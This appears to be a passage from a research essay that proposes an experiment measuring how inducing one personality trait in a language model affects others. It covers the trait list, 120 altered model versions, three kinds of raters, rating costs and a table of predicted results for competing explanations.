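| Altered versions of one model | The induced trait and the method | Effects of training that go together, including drift |

A structure in one population need not appear in the others, so the large component that Plisiecki and colleagues found is not evidence against three clusters in altered models. Developers need data from the third population to decide whether training on one trait will affect another.

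### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study of altered models would measure 15 traits. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability would be the indicators of stability. Plasticity would have four indicators instead of two, with assertiveness and enthusiasm taken from extraversion, and openness and intellect from the fifth of the Big Five. The other eight traits would represent the clusters already found: narcissism, power-seeking, risk affinity, care for the user, punitiveness, honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

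Researchers would raise and lower each of 15 traits, using both fine-tuning and system prompts. Two models would each write a set of training examples and prompts. This gives 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120 altered versions of each original model. Subtracting the lowered version's scores from those of its raised counterpart would cancel any drift they share. Further runs with neutral data would measure drift directly. The experiment would include models from at least three developers.

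There would be three informants:

- A judge model from a developer not otherwise involved would score one set of answers.
- People would score a different set, with each person rating only one trait.
- Task records would show, for example, whether a model admits a failed test, finishes a dull list or tries an unfamiliar method.

As in the studies of people, the most useful correlations would be between different traits scored by different informants, corrected for how well the informants agree on each trait. Human ratings would be the main expense. Forty ratings per trait for each version would mean 72,000 ratings per original model. Contreras paid people $2.50 to rate about six answers, and at that rate 72,000 ratings would cost about $30,000.

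| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Halo in the judge | Traits correlate in the judge's scores, but not when people or task records supply one of the two scores |
| Drift | Neutral training produces the same pattern, and the clusters disappear when lowered versions are subtracted from raised ones |
| Method or writing style | The clusters change with the training method or the model that wrote the examples |
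| One general dimension | All 105 correlations between desirable traits are positive across informants, and inducing any trait changes the others in the same proportions |
| Three clusters | Grandiosity, care and honesty remain separate across informants and methods |
| Stability and plasticity | Conscientiousness groups with agreeableness and emotional stability, while both parts of extraversion correlate with both parts of openness |

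If two traits correlate .40 in the judge's scores and .20 across informants after correction, halo and a real link could both be present. Task records would be especially important if people and judge models share stereotypes, such as that calm people are kind, because a link between staying on a frustrating task and helping a rude user would be harder to explain by a stereotype.

The same measures could also test finished models, but one original model and its 120 altered versions can't replace a sample of different finished models. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 different models, and models from the same developer would add less evidence because they share much of their training.
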